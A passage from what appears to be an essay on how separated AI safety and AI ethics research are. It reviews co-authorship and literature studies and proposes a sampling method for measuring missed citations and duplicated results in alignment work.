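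Roytburg and Miller describe the links within groups as joining people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. Taken literally, this would rule out links between the groups, because someone who has written only about safety can't share a paper with someone who has written only about ethics. The labels used to calculate the 83.1% must be less strict than that, and the result probably depends on how they separated the two groups.

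Their other measures show a smaller divide.

| Measure | Observed | With random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Links within the same group | 83.1% | Just over 50% |
| Pairs of safety and ethics researchers within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest paths between the groups that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same, for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

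Contact between the fields does depend on a handful of people, which is the warning drawn from the last two rows. But this would be nearly as true if the labels were random, because a few prolific authors connect most of the network whatever they work on.

Co-authorship is also a poor measure of awareness. A safety researcher can read and cite ethics papers for years without writing one with an ethicist. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this, and chose co-authorship to measure active collaboration. They also left out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research first appears.

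In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) review 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and argue that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on making technology safe. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, much as reliability engineers try to build machines that keep working in poor conditions. Others used ideas from control theory to keep a system within safe limits.

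This picture depends on what they counted as safety. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in papers about AI, which includes a lot of engineering work, and they left out the alignment forums. Their search ended in November 2023. Similar subject matter also doesn't show that the newer researchers had read the older work. Both papers could be right. If so, people are working on related problems without much collaboration, and some of them are probably missing useful work.

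Some separation between AI safety and AI ethics research is reasonable if their questions differ. A paper on how a network stores features, for example, may have no reason to cite one on discrimination in lending. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that direct harm to society came up in 11% of the safety papers and 78% of the ethics papers.

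Silva and Oduro also found that safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. That implies about 1,290 safety papers in 2025, more than half of the six-year total. Roytburg and Miller's data don't include two of the largest 2025 conferences, so their network may already be out of date.

### What it would take to get a rate

There doesn't seem to be a published count of how often alignment papers cite forum posts, or how often forum posts cite papers. Simultaneous discoveries are even harder to count, because alignment has nothing like the Protein Data Bank, where researchers can match two teams' results by comparing sequences. Projects in other fields have an estimated 2 to 5% risk of duplication, but there is no comparable figure for alignment yet.

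Someone could fairly easily count citations between forums and papers by collecting the links to papers in Alignment Forum posts and the references to forum posts in alignment papers. They would first have to merge the different versions of each work, since a paper that cites a preprint would otherwise seem to ignore the forum post that the preprint grew out of. The counts would show how often forum posts and papers cite each other, but not how many relevant works people had missed.

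Measuring how often alignment research duplicates or fails to cite earlier work would require sampling recent work and searching separately for what each item should have cited. A team could pick 50 papers and 50 forum posts at random from the past year. For each one, two people from neighbouring fields, such as NLP or causal inference, would look for relevant work at least a year older, using AI search tools and their own knowledge of the terms. Other experts, who didn't know what the author had cited, would then judge whether each earlier work had the same result, used the same method under another name, or was only on the same topic.

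The team would then send each author a list of the earlier works and ask which they had known about and which they considered relevant. The list should include a few invented titles, to show how often people claim to know works they don't. Together with the reference lists, the answers would help to show whether an author didn't know about a work, knew about it but didn't see its relevance, or saw its relevance but didn't cite it. For most of his examples, Casper could only infer which of these had happened.

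A sample of 100 would probably be enough for a rough estimate of the citation gap, since each item might have several relevant predecessors, but it would be too small for a good estimate of duplication. If 5 of the 100 repeated an earlier result, the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 11%. If 20 of 400 did, the range would narrow to about 3 to 8%.

The team could also find simultaneous discoveries by having a language model compare each sampled item with everything published within six months of it, and asking experts to check the closest matches. It would also need to apply the whole procedure to a sample from an established field. Otherwise, a high rate in alignment might only mean that the searchers were more thorough than Robinson and Goodman, or had a broader idea of what counts as the same result.
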